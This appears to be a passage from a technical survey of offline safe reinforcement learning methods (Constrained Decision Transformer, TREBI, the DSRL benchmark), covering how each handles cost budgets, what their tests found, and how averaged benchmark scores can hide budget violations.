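In the toy dataset, ε is 80 − 110 = −30. A program that only maximizes reward would imitate D and exceed the budget. Without D, ε would be 80 − 75 = 5, and the same program would imitate B, which is safe. The name comes from this second case, in which the safety problem reduces to ordinary offline learning. Liu and colleagues conjecture that a smaller ε makes a task harder.

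All five of their test datasets have a negative ε at a budget of 10. It ranges from −0.005 for a car that has to drive fast to −0.281 for a drone with the same task, as a fraction of the highest return in the dataset. To test the conjecture, they removed unsafe high-return trajectories from two datasets, which made ε positive, and then trained methods that ignore cost. Average normalized cost fell from 3.58 to 0.97 for Decision Transformer and from 4.20 to 0.85 for BCQ, the value-based method behind BCQ-Lagrangian.

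Liu and colleagues warn against comparing ε between tasks. The measure also assumes that a policy could reproduce every recorded trajectory. In a random environment, a single lucky episode with a high return and a low cost raises PF(κ), which can make the task look easier than it is.

### Requests that no recorded trajectory satisfies

Suppose a user of the toy dataset requests a return of 100 at a budget of 10. D returns more than 100 but costs 30, and no trajectory that costs 10 returns more than 75. Liu and colleagues call a pair of return and cost targets infeasible when the return lies above the reward frontier for that cost, as it does here.

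The formula for the ideal conditioned policy is undefined here because it divides by the probability of the requested outcome, which is zero. A real network still outputs some action, and how it generalizes determines whether that action is closer to meeting the requested return or the cost budget. It might imitate D and exceed the budget, or imitate B and fall short of the return. Such requests are common in normal use because a user who wants as much reward as the budget allows will tend to request a high return.

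CDT handles infeasible requests by relabeling. For each one, it finds the highest-return trajectory among those whose cost is within the budget. In the example, this is B, with a return of 80 and a cost of 7. CDT copies B and, at every step of the copy, adds 100 − 80 = 20 to the return-to-go and 10 − 7 = 3 to the cost-to-go. The states and actions stay the same. Training on this copy teaches the network to do what B did when a user asks for a return of 100 at a budget of 10.

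The constant offsets also match what the network will encounter at run time. Suppose that B had earned 50 and incurred a cost of 4 by the middle of the episode. The table gives each pair as return-to-go and cost-to-go:

| Point in the episode | Original labels of B | Labels of the copy | Countdown from the request, if the policy repeats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 and 7 | 100 and 10 | 100 and 10 |
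| Middle | 30 and 3 | 50 and 6 | 50 and 6 |
| End | 0 and 0 | 20 and 3 | 20 and 3 |

The last two columns are identical, so relabeled copies supply episodes that end with part of the budget unused, which the original recordings lack. The chosen trajectory never exceeds the budget, so CDT still has no examples to follow once it has gone over.

To create many such examples, the program repeatedly draws a random budget from the range of costs in the dataset and a random return above the reward frontier for that budget, then adds the matching copy. In these copies, the cost-to-go is an upper limit, since a trajectory that cost 7 is labeled 10. The original trajectories still teach the network to match their exact cost. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* objects to this matching because it treats return and cost alike, whereas the task is to maximize return and limit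 cost.

Relabeling can also make many copies of a trajectory that had the best return under a budget only by luck. Liu and colleagues use two safeguards. The first samples a trajectory from the neighborhood of the best one instead of always using the best. The second divides the plane of costs and returns into a grid and deletes trajectories from cells that contain very few. To test these safeguards, Liu and colleagues falsified the records of up to 2% of the costly trajectories in one drone dataset to make them look safe. With the first safeguard, the normalized cost stayed between 0.31 and 0.86, compared with 0.58 on clean data. With the second, it stayed below 1 until the share of false records reached 2%, when it rose to 1.32. The second safeguard also deleted some normal trajectories.

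### CDT's original results

The main experiment used five simulated robot tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym. In the Run tasks, a car, a drone or a four-legged "ant" earns reward for moving fast and incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, a car or drone earns reward for moving in a circle and incurs a cost at each step outside a safe zone narrower than the circle. Episodes last 100 to 300 steps. The budget was 10, and each result averages 20 episodes from each of 3 training runs. CDT used the same settings on every task.

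The table shows the normalized cost and the average return, which is scaled so that the best trajectory in each dataset scores 100. It lists Car-Run, the task of driving a car fast, separately because the averages depend heavily on it.

| Method | Return | Normalized cost, all five tasks | Car-Run | Other four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| CDT without the entropy term | 82.5 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
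| CDT without relabeling | 85.0 | 1.54 | 1.89 | 1.45 |
| CDT with deterministic actions | 86.0 | 4.55 | 17.53 | 1.30 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost token | 86.4 | 4.42 | 11.83 | 2.57 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories only | 71.0 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

CDT met the budget on all five tasks. Its average normalized cost of 0.72 corresponds to a realized cost of 7.2 and a budget gap of −2.8. Decision Transformer with only a cost token added had an average realized cost of 44 and exceeded the budget on every task. The value-based methods, including two designed for offline safety, had average normalized costs between 1.2 and 3.0.

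Without relabeling, CDT exceeded the budget on all five tasks, by 35% to 89%. The evidence for random actions depends more on one task, Car-Run, where the deterministic version incurred a cost of 175 in 200-step episodes. This raised its average normalized cost across the five tasks to 4.55, although its normalized cost on the other four was between 1.0 and 1.43. Removing the entropy term made little difference, although the normalized cost on one task rose to 1.07.

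The Car-Run failures are odd because the task is easy. Its ε is close to zero, and a policy that imitated the whole dataset, with no requested return or cost, had a normalized cost of 0.01. Both deterministic transformers also earned slightly more than the best recorded trajectory. The most likely explanation is that a high requested return pushed them into behavior that the data didn't cover and therefore gave no cost information about.

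Imitating only safe trajectories also met every budget, so the reason to prefer CDT is its return, which was higher on all five tasks. But about half of its average advantage comes from the drone on the Run task, where CDT scored 64 and safe imitation scored 33.

In another imitation test, Liu and colleagues trained a policy only on trajectories whose cost was close to the budget of 10, but the policy's own cost varied widely between tasks. It was about 0 on Car-Run, 2 and 9 on the Circle tasks, 10 on the ant task, and 36 on Drone-Run. Small errors in copying a drone's actions can evidently take it over a limit that the original trajectory only approached.

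### Changing one request at a time

The results above are for a single budget. To test whether CDT could adapt to new budgets without retraining, Liu and colleagues fixed the requested return and varied the requested cost. On every task, CDT's realized cost rose with the requested cost and stayed below it. They compared CDT with a simpler policy that takes only the current state and the budget as inputs, with no history, requested return or countdown. This policy also adapted to budgets within the range of the data. When the budget exceeded the highest cost in the dataset, the simpler policy's realized cost rose sharply on Car-Run and its return dropped on the other tasks, while CDT's cost leveled off.

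This failure is reassuring, since a policy that doesn't use all of an unusually large budget still stays within it. SaFormer's tests outside the data instead used budgets below any recorded cost, where a policy whose cost levels off exceeds its budget.

The second sweep fixed the requested cost and raised the requested return until the two conflicted. With relabeling, the realized return rose and then leveled off, and the cost stayed within the budget. Without relabeling, the cost kept rising with the requested return and eventually exceeded the budget. This is the most direct evidence that relabeling works as intended. It also shows that a policy without relabeling may be safe at one requested return and unsafe at another under the same budget. Liu and colleagues caution that poorly chosen targets can worsen performance even with the full method.

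### What the datasets made easier

Liu and colleagues generated their data by training a safe learning algorithm in the simulator. They raised its cost limit gradually, from 5 or 10 up to 80, and recorded every episode. They divided the plane of costs and returns into a grid and kept a fixed number of randomly chosen trajectories from each cell.

This procedure gives a conditioned policy good examples for a wide range of budgets, because the algorithm that collected the data was trained to maximize return under each cost limit. The grid filter then evens out joint coverage, which is how often the dataset contains episodes with both the requested return and the requested cost. If an operator's records held 1,000 episodes with a cost near 60 and 20 with a cost near 10, keeping 20 of each would represent both budgets equally. The bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues allows a larger shortfall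 when the requested outcome is rarer, so more even coverage strengthens the guarantee for rare requests. It also leaves fewer gaps between budgets where the network has to interpolate.

Records from ordinary operation are unlikely to be so evenly spread. A shipping company's logs would mostly show its usual routes and speeds, with few examples of sailing well under a much tighter limit. SaFormer's torque data are closer to this situation, and SaFormer missed more than half of the 10th-percentile budgets. The two results suggest that CDT's original tests were favorable to it, although the costs, robots and methods all differ, so the results aren't directly comparable.

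Later experiments deliberately varied the data coverage. In June 2023, Liu and colleagues removed the higher-reward half of the low-cost trajectories from datasets of the same kind, and the costs of the trained policies usually rose. *OASIS* (2024) also tests CDT on datasets with few safe demonstrations.

CDT did worse in later tests than on the first five tasks, even with filtered data. In the DSRL benchmark of June 2023, its average normalized cost was slightly above 1 on both groups of robot tasks. In 2025, Wachi and colleagues found that trained CDT policies exceeded the requested cost on some tasks and fell far below it on others.

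## June 2023: diffusion planning with a budget that changes during use

TREBI (Trajectory-based REal-time Budget Inference) uses the budget only when it generates a plan, whereas SaFormer and CDT learn during training how behavior should change with the budget. Lin and colleagues, from Sun Yat-sen University and the Chinese shopping and delivery company Meituan, designed TREBI for situations in which each episode can have a different budget that is unknown until the policy is in use. TREBI trains a Diffuser on the recorded trajectories, along with two networks that predict a trajectory's return and cost. During planning, guidance pushes the plan toward lower cost if its predicted cost exceeds the budget.

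### The best trajectories within the budget

TREBI starts from a probability distribution over whole trajectories. Let p_β(τ) be the distribution that the behavior policy produces. The task is to find the distribution q(τ) that solves

maximize E[R(τ)] subject to C(τ) ≤ κ with probability one, and D(q ‖ p_β) ≤ ε.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p_β) over trajectories drawn from q. It is zero when q equals p_β and grows as q gives more probability to trajectories that are rare in the data. Limiting it to ε keeps the plans close to recorded behavior, where estimates of return and cost are more reliable.

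Lin and colleagues prove that the solution is

q*(τ) = p_β(τ) · exp(αR(τ)) / Z if C(τ) ≤ κ, and 0 otherwise.

Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and α sets how strongly the distribution favors high returns. In theory α depends on κ and ε, but the experiments use α = 0.1 throughout.

For example, the toy dataset from the discussion of CDT has four trajectories, with costs of 4, 7, 10 and 30 and returns of 60, 80, 75 and 110. If they are equally common, a budget of 10 removes the last trajectory and gives the first three probabilities of 8%, 57% and 35%. A budget of 5 leaves only the first. As with SaFormer, the user sets only the budget.

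The solution exists only if the behavior policy stays within the budget with probability at least e^(−ε). The safe distribution closest to the data is the data distribution with the over-budget trajectories removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. Its divergence from the data is minus the logarithm of the share that remains. If one episode in a hundred is within the budget, ε must be at least 4.6, and if none is, no value of ε is large enough.

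### When the cost gradient takes over

Diffuser's guidance requires a preference that changes smoothly from one trajectory to the next, but q* drops abruptly to zero at the budget. TREBI therefore replaces the strict limit with a penalty of n for each unit of cost above it. At each denoising pass, the guidance term is

- α∇R(τ), if the predicted cost is at most the remaining budget
- α(∇R(τ) − n∇C(τ)), if the predicted cost is higher.

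The gradient, ∇, shows how a small change to each entry in the plan would alter the prediction. Only the reward gradient acts while the predicted cost is within the remaining budget. Once the predicted cost exceeds the budget, both gradients act, but the cost gradient usually far outweighs the reward gradient because n is 100 or 1,000.

Suppose that increasing one planned action raises the predicted return at a rate of 5 and the predicted cost at a rate of 2. With n = 100, the guidance on that action is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 when the predicted cost is below the budget and 0.1 × (5 − 200) = −19.5 when it is above. Under a budget of 10, a rise in predicted cost from 9.9 to 10.1 is enough to reverse the guidance.

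At each step of the episode, the program does the following:

1. It observes the current state and fills several tables with random noise.
2. It denoises each table as Diffuser does, but in every pass it also predicts the cost and applies the matching guidance term.
3. Among the finished plans with a predicted cost within the remaining budget, it selects the one with the highest predicted return.
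4. It executes the first action of that plan, observes the cost and updates the remaining budget.

### The remaining budget

Lin and colleagues allow later costs to count for less than earlier ones. A discount factor γ, at most 1, multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ. The remaining budget at step t is

zₜ = (κ − discounted cost so far) / γᵗ,

which the program can update with zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ. The table uses a budget of 10 and γ = 0.9:

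| Step | Remaining budget before the step | Cost of the step | Remaining budget after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | (10 − 1) / 0.9 = 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | (10 − 0) / 0.9 = 11.1 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 4 | (11.1 − 4) / 0.9 = 7.9 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 2 | (7.9 − 2) / 0.9 = 6.6 |

The program divides by γ because the first step of every new plan has full weight. The remaining budget can therefore rise after a step with zero cost. With γ = 1, the rule becomes the simple countdown that CDT uses.

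The budget limits the discounted sum of costs, which gives later costs less weight. In the tests with walking robots, the discount factor γ was 0.99 and episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, so a cost at step 500 counted for less than 1% of the same cost at the start. A policy could incur much higher costs late in the episode and still meet the budget.

TREBI compares the remaining budget with a predicted cost instead of feeding the budget into a network. This helps when the agent has already exceeded its budget, because TREBI applies the cost gradient for the rest of the episode, while CDT has no examples to follow. An operator could also raise or lower the remaining budget at any step. Lin and colleagues changed the budget only between episodes, but Chen and colleagues tested changes within an episode in their 2026 work on decoupled guidance. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025)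 also counts down the remaining budget, but in a value-based method rather than a planner.

Replanning lets the program correct its plan when an earlier prediction was wrong. It also matters because each plan covers only 32 or 128 steps of a 1,000-step episode. Lin and colleagues describe replanning at fixed intervals, but in their main tests they replanned after every action. On one HalfCheetah dataset, replanning every four steps slightly lowered the reward and caused only minor violations at most of the budgets. On a pendulum task, longer plans improved both reward and safety.

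### What the guarantee covers

Lin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the real cost of a trajectory drawn from q* is at most

κ + Σ γᵗ · k / √N(sₜ, aₜ).

N(s, a) is the number of times the state-action pair (s, a) appears in the dataset, and k is a constant that depends on δ and on how quickly cost estimates improve with more data. The sum allows for errors in the cost estimates due to limited data. If γ = 1, k = 1 and a 100-step episode passes only through pairs that appear 100 times each, its cost may exceed the budget by 100 × 0.1 = 10. If each pair appears only once, the excess may reach 100. Robots' positions and speeds almost never repeat exactly, so the bound offers little practical assurance for them.

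The proof also assumes that the model reproduces the recorded costs accurately and that the program samples from q* itself. It does not account for errors in the diffusion model or the two predictors, or for the effect of replacing the strict limit with a penalty.

Random environments create another gap, because the agent may plan one trajectory and get another. In the earlier example of a safe action and a gamble, every trajectory that q* keeps for a budget of 5 is within the budget. But if returns are equal, acting on these plans has the same result as requesting a cost of at most 5, and one episode in six still costs 20. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a trajectory distribution is strictly equivalent to choosing a policy only in deterministic environments. In other environments, they rely on a small ε to limit the difference, but a small ε also limits how far the planner can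 improve on the data.

### Tests in simulation

The simulated tests used 13 datasets from policies that ignored the cost limit. Nine were D4RL recordings of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with the robot's speed as the cost of each step. Speed also contributes to the reward, so a tighter budget reduces the return a policy can achieve. The other four datasets each covered a different task: a pendulum had to balance while avoiding certain angles, a robot arm had to reach a target without entering an unsafe region, a car had to circle within a safe zone, and a ball had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles.

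For each dataset, Lin and colleagues set a maximum budget equal to the average cost without any constraint. This was 60 for the pendulum, 14 for the arm, 150 for the car and between 384 and 731 for HalfCheetah. They tested budgets of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of this maximum, running 60 episodes at each. The highest budget is an easy test of average cost because a policy that ignored the budget would still meet it on average, though keeping every episode below it is harder.

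Two of the four value-based baselines, BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ, needed a new training run for every budget. The other two, BCORLE(λ) and BCQ-Sauté, needed only one run. BCORLE(λ) takes the Lagrange multiplier as an input and searches for the value that suits the budget, while BCQ-Sauté adds the remaining budget to the state and penalizes the agent for exhausting it. CDT had appeared only a few months earlier and was not among the baselines.

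TREBI generally violated its budgets less than the baselines and earned a competitive reward. Box plots show the spread of costs across episodes. On the walking robots, nearly all of TREBI's episodes stayed within budget at 60% of the maximum and above. On some datasets, no method met the budget at 20% and 40%, even on average. Lin and colleagues suggest that these datasets contain too few low-cost trajectories, which fits the condition for q* to exist. TREBI did better at low budgets on the medium-replay data, which come from weaker and slower policies and so include more low-cost episodes.

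The penalty n needed to be large but not extreme. On the pendulum task, raising it at first improved both reward and safety, but a value of 10,000 made both worse. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss of the smoothness that guidance requires.

### An advertising trial

Lin and colleagues also ran TREBI for ten days on a real advertising platform. Advertisers set a maximum daily payment and a target return on investment, meaning the sales they expect for each unit they pay. A bidding program scales each bid by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Its reward is the total advertisers pay the platform, and its constraint is that each advertiser's sales must reach the target return multiplied by the maximum payment.

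This constraint sets a minimum, so Lin and colleagues reversed the signs to express it as a budget. If an advertiser will pay up to 100 and wants 3 units of sales for each unit paid, sales must reach 300. The budget is then −300, and a sale worth 50 has a cost of −50. Every episode starts in violation of its constraint and can meet it only as sales accumulate, whereas a safety budget starts full and runs down.

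The training data contained about 1.9 billion bidding records from 42,376 advertisers over a month. For the evaluation, Lin and colleagues sampled about 486 million records from 29,660 advertisers. Each advertiser switched among the five algorithms so that differences between advertisers would not distort the comparison. Budgets ranged from 20 to around 2,000. Retraining BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ for each budget was impractical, so both used the average budget.

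| Method | Total payments relative to BCQ-Lagrangian | Episodes that missed the sales target |
|---|---|---|
| TREBI | +7.15% | 14.69% |
| BCORLE(λ) | +1.55% | 18.66% |
| CPQ | −0.76% | 20.75% |
| BCQ-Sauté | −2.55% | 21.49% |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0 | 22.94% |

TREBI had the highest payments and the fewest violations. The comparison with BCORLE(λ) is the most informative, because that method also adapts to each budget and had placed the bids for 60% of the advertisers in the training data. TREBI still missed the target in about one episode in seven, whereas in the theory the probability of meeting it is one. Customers' purchases are partly random, so perfect compliance may have been impossible for any bidder. The violation rate also doesn't distinguish near misses from large shortfalls.

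### Later tests with tight budgets

TREBI did much worse when other researchers tested it with small budgets on the DSRL tasks. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024), it met the budget on 5 of 26 tasks, and CDT met it on 8.

| Tasks | Budget | TREBI, normalized cost | TREBI, budget gap | CDT, normalized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
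| 9 navigation and speed-limit tasks | 10 | 1.36 | +3.6 | 4.31 |
| 8 Run and Circle tasks | 5 | 2.45 | +7.3 | 2.09 |
| 9 driving tasks | 5 | 3.18 | +10.9 | 1.45 |

The 2026 tests by Chen and colleagues used a budget of 10 on all 38 DSRL tasks. TREBI's average normalized cost was 1.94, and it stayed within the budget on 14 tasks. TREBI's results on the nine navigation and speed-limit tasks are identical in both comparisons, so the two are not fully independent. On the driving tasks, TREBI's average realized cost was about 16 under a budget of 5 in the first comparison and about 8 under a budget of 10 in the second. A looser budget should not halve the cost, so differences in training or settings probably had a large effect.

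### Predicting the cost of a half-formed plan

TREBI has to predict cost at every denoising pass, including early ones when the plan is still mostly noise. Its predictor is trained on noisy copies of recorded trajectories to minimize squared error, so the best prediction is the average cost of the clean trajectories that a noisy one could have come from.

Because the predicted cost is an average over possible trajectories, it can miss a violation. Suppose a partly denoised plan is equally likely to become a trajectory with a cost of 0 or one with a cost of 20. The predicted cost is 10, so under a budget of 10 the cost gradient stays off, even though the plan has a 50% chance of exceeding the budget. Choosing among fully denoised plans can catch some of these errors, but only if the predictor is accurate on those plans and at least one of them is safe.

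*Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) derives the guidance needed to sample from the intended distribution. This guidance averages the preference h over the possible clean versions of each noisy trajectory, then takes the logarithm of that average. In the example, it would push the plan toward the low-cost version even while the average cost was within the budget. The paper also shows that earlier guided samplers, including Diffuser, do not guarantee the intended distribution even with unlimited data. TREBI uses Diffuser's form of guidance. Zheng and colleagues call predictors of this kind hard to train, and Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that the predictors' estimates correlated only weakly with true cost on several DSRL tasks.

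Planning is also slow, because each action requires many denoising passes with gradients from the predictors. Chen and colleagues measured 1.1 decisions per second for TREBI on an Nvidia A6000 graphics processor, or about 15 minutes for a 1,000-step episode. Replanning every four steps would cut this to roughly four minutes. Lin and colleagues also suggest starting each plan from the previous one, as Janner and colleagues had done with Diffuser. On a Hopper task without a cost budget, the planner in *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025) saves a lot of time this way with little loss of reward, taking 58 milliseconds per action with ten denoising passes on an Nvidia RTX 4090.

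## June 2023: a common benchmark and how it scores safety

SaFormer, CDT and TREBI each use different tasks, costs and budgets, which makes their results hard to compare. In June 2023 Liu and colleagues, the group that had developed CDT, released three software packages to provide a common test. DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) contains the recorded data, FSRL contains the algorithms that collected most of it, and OSRL contains ready-made versions of offline methods, including CDT. Later papers on conditioned policies mostly test on DSRL. Its main score averages results over three budgets, so a policy can exceed one of them and still count as safe.

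### The 38 tasks

| Simulator | Tasks | What the agent does | Steps per episode | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation | 16 | A point robot or a car reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes an object or drives in circles, and avoids hazards | 500 or 1,000 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, speed limits | 5 | A simulated robot moves forward without exceeding a speed limit | 1,000 | 20, 40, 80 |
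| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | A ball, car, drone or ant runs or circles within set limits | 100 to 500 | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | A car drives on easy, medium or hard roads in sparse, average or dense traffic | 1,000 | 10, 20, 40 |

The names of the navigation tasks combine an agent, a task and a difficulty level, as *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) explains. For example, CarCircle1 is the Circle task with the car as the agent, at the first of two levels. Bullet-Safety-Gym has a very similar task called CarCircle, without a number. In MetaDrive, the car incurs costs for collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

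To collect the robot data, Liu and colleagues trained several safe learning algorithms in the simulators while gradually raising or lowering their cost limits. They kept the policies' actions fairly random because a policy that settles into one behavior early can't adapt when the limit changes. They then merged the recordings and thinned out crowded regions of the cost-return plane, as they had for CDT's first datasets. For the driving tasks, they varied how aggressively a rule-based driver drove. The collection has more than 75,000 trajectories, with 651 to 5,728 per task.

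DSRL therefore has the same wide and even coverage that favored CDT in its original tests. Users can make the data less favorable with filters that thin the dataset, remove a region of the cost–return plane, or relabel some high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward. CDT's costs changed little when the datasets shrank, and less than those of BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ.

Coverage is harder to judge in the Goal, Button and Push tasks, where the starting layout is random. Some recordings combine a high return with a low cost only because nothing stood between the robot and its goal. If a user requests that return and cost in every episode, the request will be impossible to meet in many layouts. The bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues does not cover this case, because it assumes that the behavior policy sometimes achieves the requested outcome from every starting state.

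### What the first tests found

Liu and colleagues tested each method at three budgets, with three training runs and 20 episodes per run, or 180 episodes per task. They used the simulators to choose each method's settings, and tuned the safety-related ones at a budget of 40. Someone with only a dataset could not tune settings this way, so the results show what the methods can achieve when well tuned.

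Each cell in the table gives the average return, then the average normalized cost. A return of 0 is the lowest on record for the task and 100 the highest. The last column counts the tasks with an average normalized cost below 1.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive | Safe tasks, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 54; 1.06 | 68; 1.04 | 42; 0.80 | 21 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories | 34; 0.75 | 52; 0.82 | 18; 0.58 | 31 |
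| Imitation of all trajectories | 46; 3.03 | 64; 3.36 | 42; 2.06 | 7 |
| CPQ | 27; 2.79 | 33; 1.12 | −6; 0.06 | 20 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 50; 3.29 | 74; 3.11 | 54; 2.05 | 8 |
| COptiDICE | 37; 2.65 | 55; 2.55 | 58; 2.77 | 8 |

CDT balanced return and cost better than the value-based methods, but it was less safe than a policy that imitated only the safe trajectories. It counted as safe on all five speed-limit tasks and on none of the eight Goal and Button tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute its difficulties to randomness in the environment, which fits the theory of conditioned policies. Randomness can't be the whole explanation, because CDT also had trouble with the Circle tasks. Its normalized cost was 1.73 on CarCircle1, a Safety-Gymnasium task, and 0.95 on the nearly identical CarCircle. The researchers point out that Safety-Gymnasium episodes are longer and that each step covers less simulated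 time.

The number of tasks on which a method counts as safe is a poor guide to how well it controls its cost. CPQ is safe on 20 tasks, almost as many as CDT, but nine of those are driving tasks on which it incurred almost no cost and received less reward than the worst recorded trajectory. Imitating all the data uses no safety information but still counts as safe on seven tasks, so a method can pass those tasks by copying the typical behavior in the dataset.

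### What an average over three budgets hides

In Safety-Gymnasium, the score for a task is

(C₂₀/20 + C₄₀/40 + C₈₀/80) / 3,

where C₂₀ is the realized cost when the budget is 20, and so on. Suppose a policy ignores its budget and always incurs a cost of 30. Its normalized costs are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.875. The policy counts as safe although it exceeded the tightest budget by half. In general, a policy with the same cost at every budget passes if that cost is at most 34.3, which is 71% above the tightest budget. For the tasks with budgets of 10, 20 and 40, the highest passing cost is 17.1.

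The table compares this policy with three others. The last column is the average absolute budget gap.

| Policy | Realized costs at budgets of 20, 40 and 80 | Average normalized cost | Safe? | Average size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its budget | 30, 30, 30 | 0.875 | Yes | 23.3 |
| Follows its budget closely | 21, 41, 81 | 1.03 | No | 1.0 |
| Does almost nothing | 2, 2, 2 | 0.06 | Yes | 44.7 |
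| Exceeds only the loosest budget | 10, 20, 100 | 0.75 | Yes | 16.7 |

The only policy that fails is the one that came closest to the requested costs. A budget is an upper limit, which is a reason to be strict about small violations. But the same score passes the policy in the last row, which exceeded one budget by 20 units, because it stayed far enough below the other two. The score also weights costs unevenly, since one unit at a budget of 20 affects the average as much as four units at a budget of 80.

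Liu and colleagues introduced the average to test whether methods could handle a range of safety requirements, and they compare it to summary measures such as the area under a curve. It tests this better than a single budget would. Other papers adopted it, including *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). However, the average does not show whether a policy kept to each budget.

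Each realized cost is an average over episodes, so the score also doesn't show how many episodes exceeded the budget, or by how much. The standard deviations in the 2024 journal version of the benchmark could give some indication. That version describes them as covering all 180 episodes, but this can't be true of every entry. A policy that imitates all the data doesn't take a budget as input, so its normalized cost is four times as high at a budget of 20 as at 80. That difference alone would make the standard deviation across all episodes at least 53% of the mean. On CarCircle1, Liu and colleagues give this policy a normalized cost of 4.39 with a deviation of 0.10, or about 2%. The deviation may describe variation between training runs instead. CDT's deviation on the same task is also about 2% of its mean, so it probably doesn't measure how much the cost varied between episodes.

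For COptiDICE, a method that reweights the recorded states and actions to meet a cost limit, the deviations do seem to include the differences between budgets. On the four Circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, they are between 52.9% and 53.7% of the mean, almost exactly what the same realized cost at every budget would produce. Liu and colleagues trained COptiDICE separately for each budget, but this apparently did little to make its cost follow the budget on these tasks. The averages, between 5.5 and 8.6, show that COptiDICE was unsafe but not whether its cost changed with the budget.

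### One method, several scores

Later papers often use CDT as a baseline, but the scores they report for it vary widely. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces an extension of CDT called RCDT, reports a normalized cost of 1.78 for CDT on CarCircle1. Chen and colleagues report 6.91 in their 2026 work on decoupled guidance.

| Source of CDT's scores | Budgets | Training runs | Safe tasks | CarCircle1 | PointPush2 | HalfCheetah with a speed limit |
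|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Three, averaged | 3 | 21 of 38 | 1.73 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | The same three, averaged | 5 | 23 of 34 | 1.78 | 1.69 | 0.04 |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 only | 3 | 16 of 38 | 6.91 | 2.54 | 1.90 |

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) also report 1.73 for CarCircle1 in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. This doesn't confirm the original result, because their CDT scores are identical to those of Liu and colleagues on all 29 robot tasks, and they say they took some baseline results from DSRL.

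Most of the difference between the two papers' scores on CarCircle1 comes from the budget. At a budget of 10, a normalized cost of 6.91 is a realized cost of about 69. A constant realized cost of 61 would give an average normalized cost of 1.78 over budgets of 20, 40 and 80. The two papers' policies may have behaved much alike, even though one score is nearly four times the other.

However, the average of 1.78 could also come from other realized costs, such as 36, 71 and 142. A policy with those costs would respond strongly to its budget but exceed it by about 78% each time, and its cost at a budget of 10 would likely be near 18. The result of Chen and colleagues is much closer to the first explanation, in which CDT barely responds to the budget on this task. Separate results for each budget would show which explanation is correct.

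A tighter budget also lowers the scores of other methods. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues tested their method, CAPS, under several cost limits in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and its best version was safe on 34 of 38 tasks. When Chen and colleagues tested CAPS at a budget of 10, it was safe on 21. They chose this budget as a stricter test. It is half the lowest budget in the original protocol for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

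**Training runs and code.** The first two rows of the table use the same budgets. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reran CDT with the OSRL code and its recommended settings, leaving out the four Button tasks. Of the 34 tasks that both papers cover, four changed from unsafe to safe and two from safe to unsafe.

Some of these changes are small, such as the fall in CDT's BallCircle score from 1.07 to 0.94. Eight of CDT's 38 original scores were within 0.1 of the safety threshold, so minor variation can change the count of safe tasks. CDT's score on PointPush2 changed much more, rising from 0.65 to 1.69, although the journal version of the benchmark gives a standard deviation of only 0.03. That deviation greatly understates how much the result can change when another group repeats the experiment. The rerun used five training runs instead of three, and the random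 seeds, software versions or requested returns may also have differed. The published scores are not enough to separate these causes.

The budget is unlikely to explain the difference in CDT's results on the HalfCheetah task. CDT's average normalized cost of 0.01 means that its realized cost was below 4 at each of the three original budgets. In the rerun, it was at most 11 at each of them. Chen and colleagues requested a cost of 10, lower than any of those budgets, and CDT incurred 19. Unless the tighter budget somehow raised CDT's cost, the cause must be in the training, the code or the requested return.

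Differences also go the other way. On BallRun, CDT's average over budgets of 10, 20 and 40 was 1.16 in the original tests, while Chen and colleagues measured a cost of zero at a budget of 10. A new method's lead over CDT is therefore more convincing when the same researchers ran both methods under the same conditions than when they copied CDT's score from an earlier paper.

### What a test of budget accuracy should report

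The benchmark's four criteria, in order of importance, are safety, reward, performance on unfamiliar conditions, and resistance to misleading data. It has no criterion for how closely the realized cost follows the requested cost, but Liu and colleagues list adapting to new budgets without retraining as an open problem. They considered CDT and SaFormer the only methods at the time that could do it effectively.

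A test of budget accuracy would need the same 180 episodes but a fuller report of the results:

- **The realized cost at each budget, in the original units.** Readers can then calculate the gap and the normalized cost themselves. The average size of the gap is a useful summary, but it treats caution and violation alike, so the signed gaps should appear with it.
- **The share of episodes over budget, and the average cost of the worst tenth.** The average over all episodes shows neither.
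- **The requested return.** CDT's cost can depend on it, particularly when the return and the budget conflict. A test that changes both at once can't show which of them changed the behavior.
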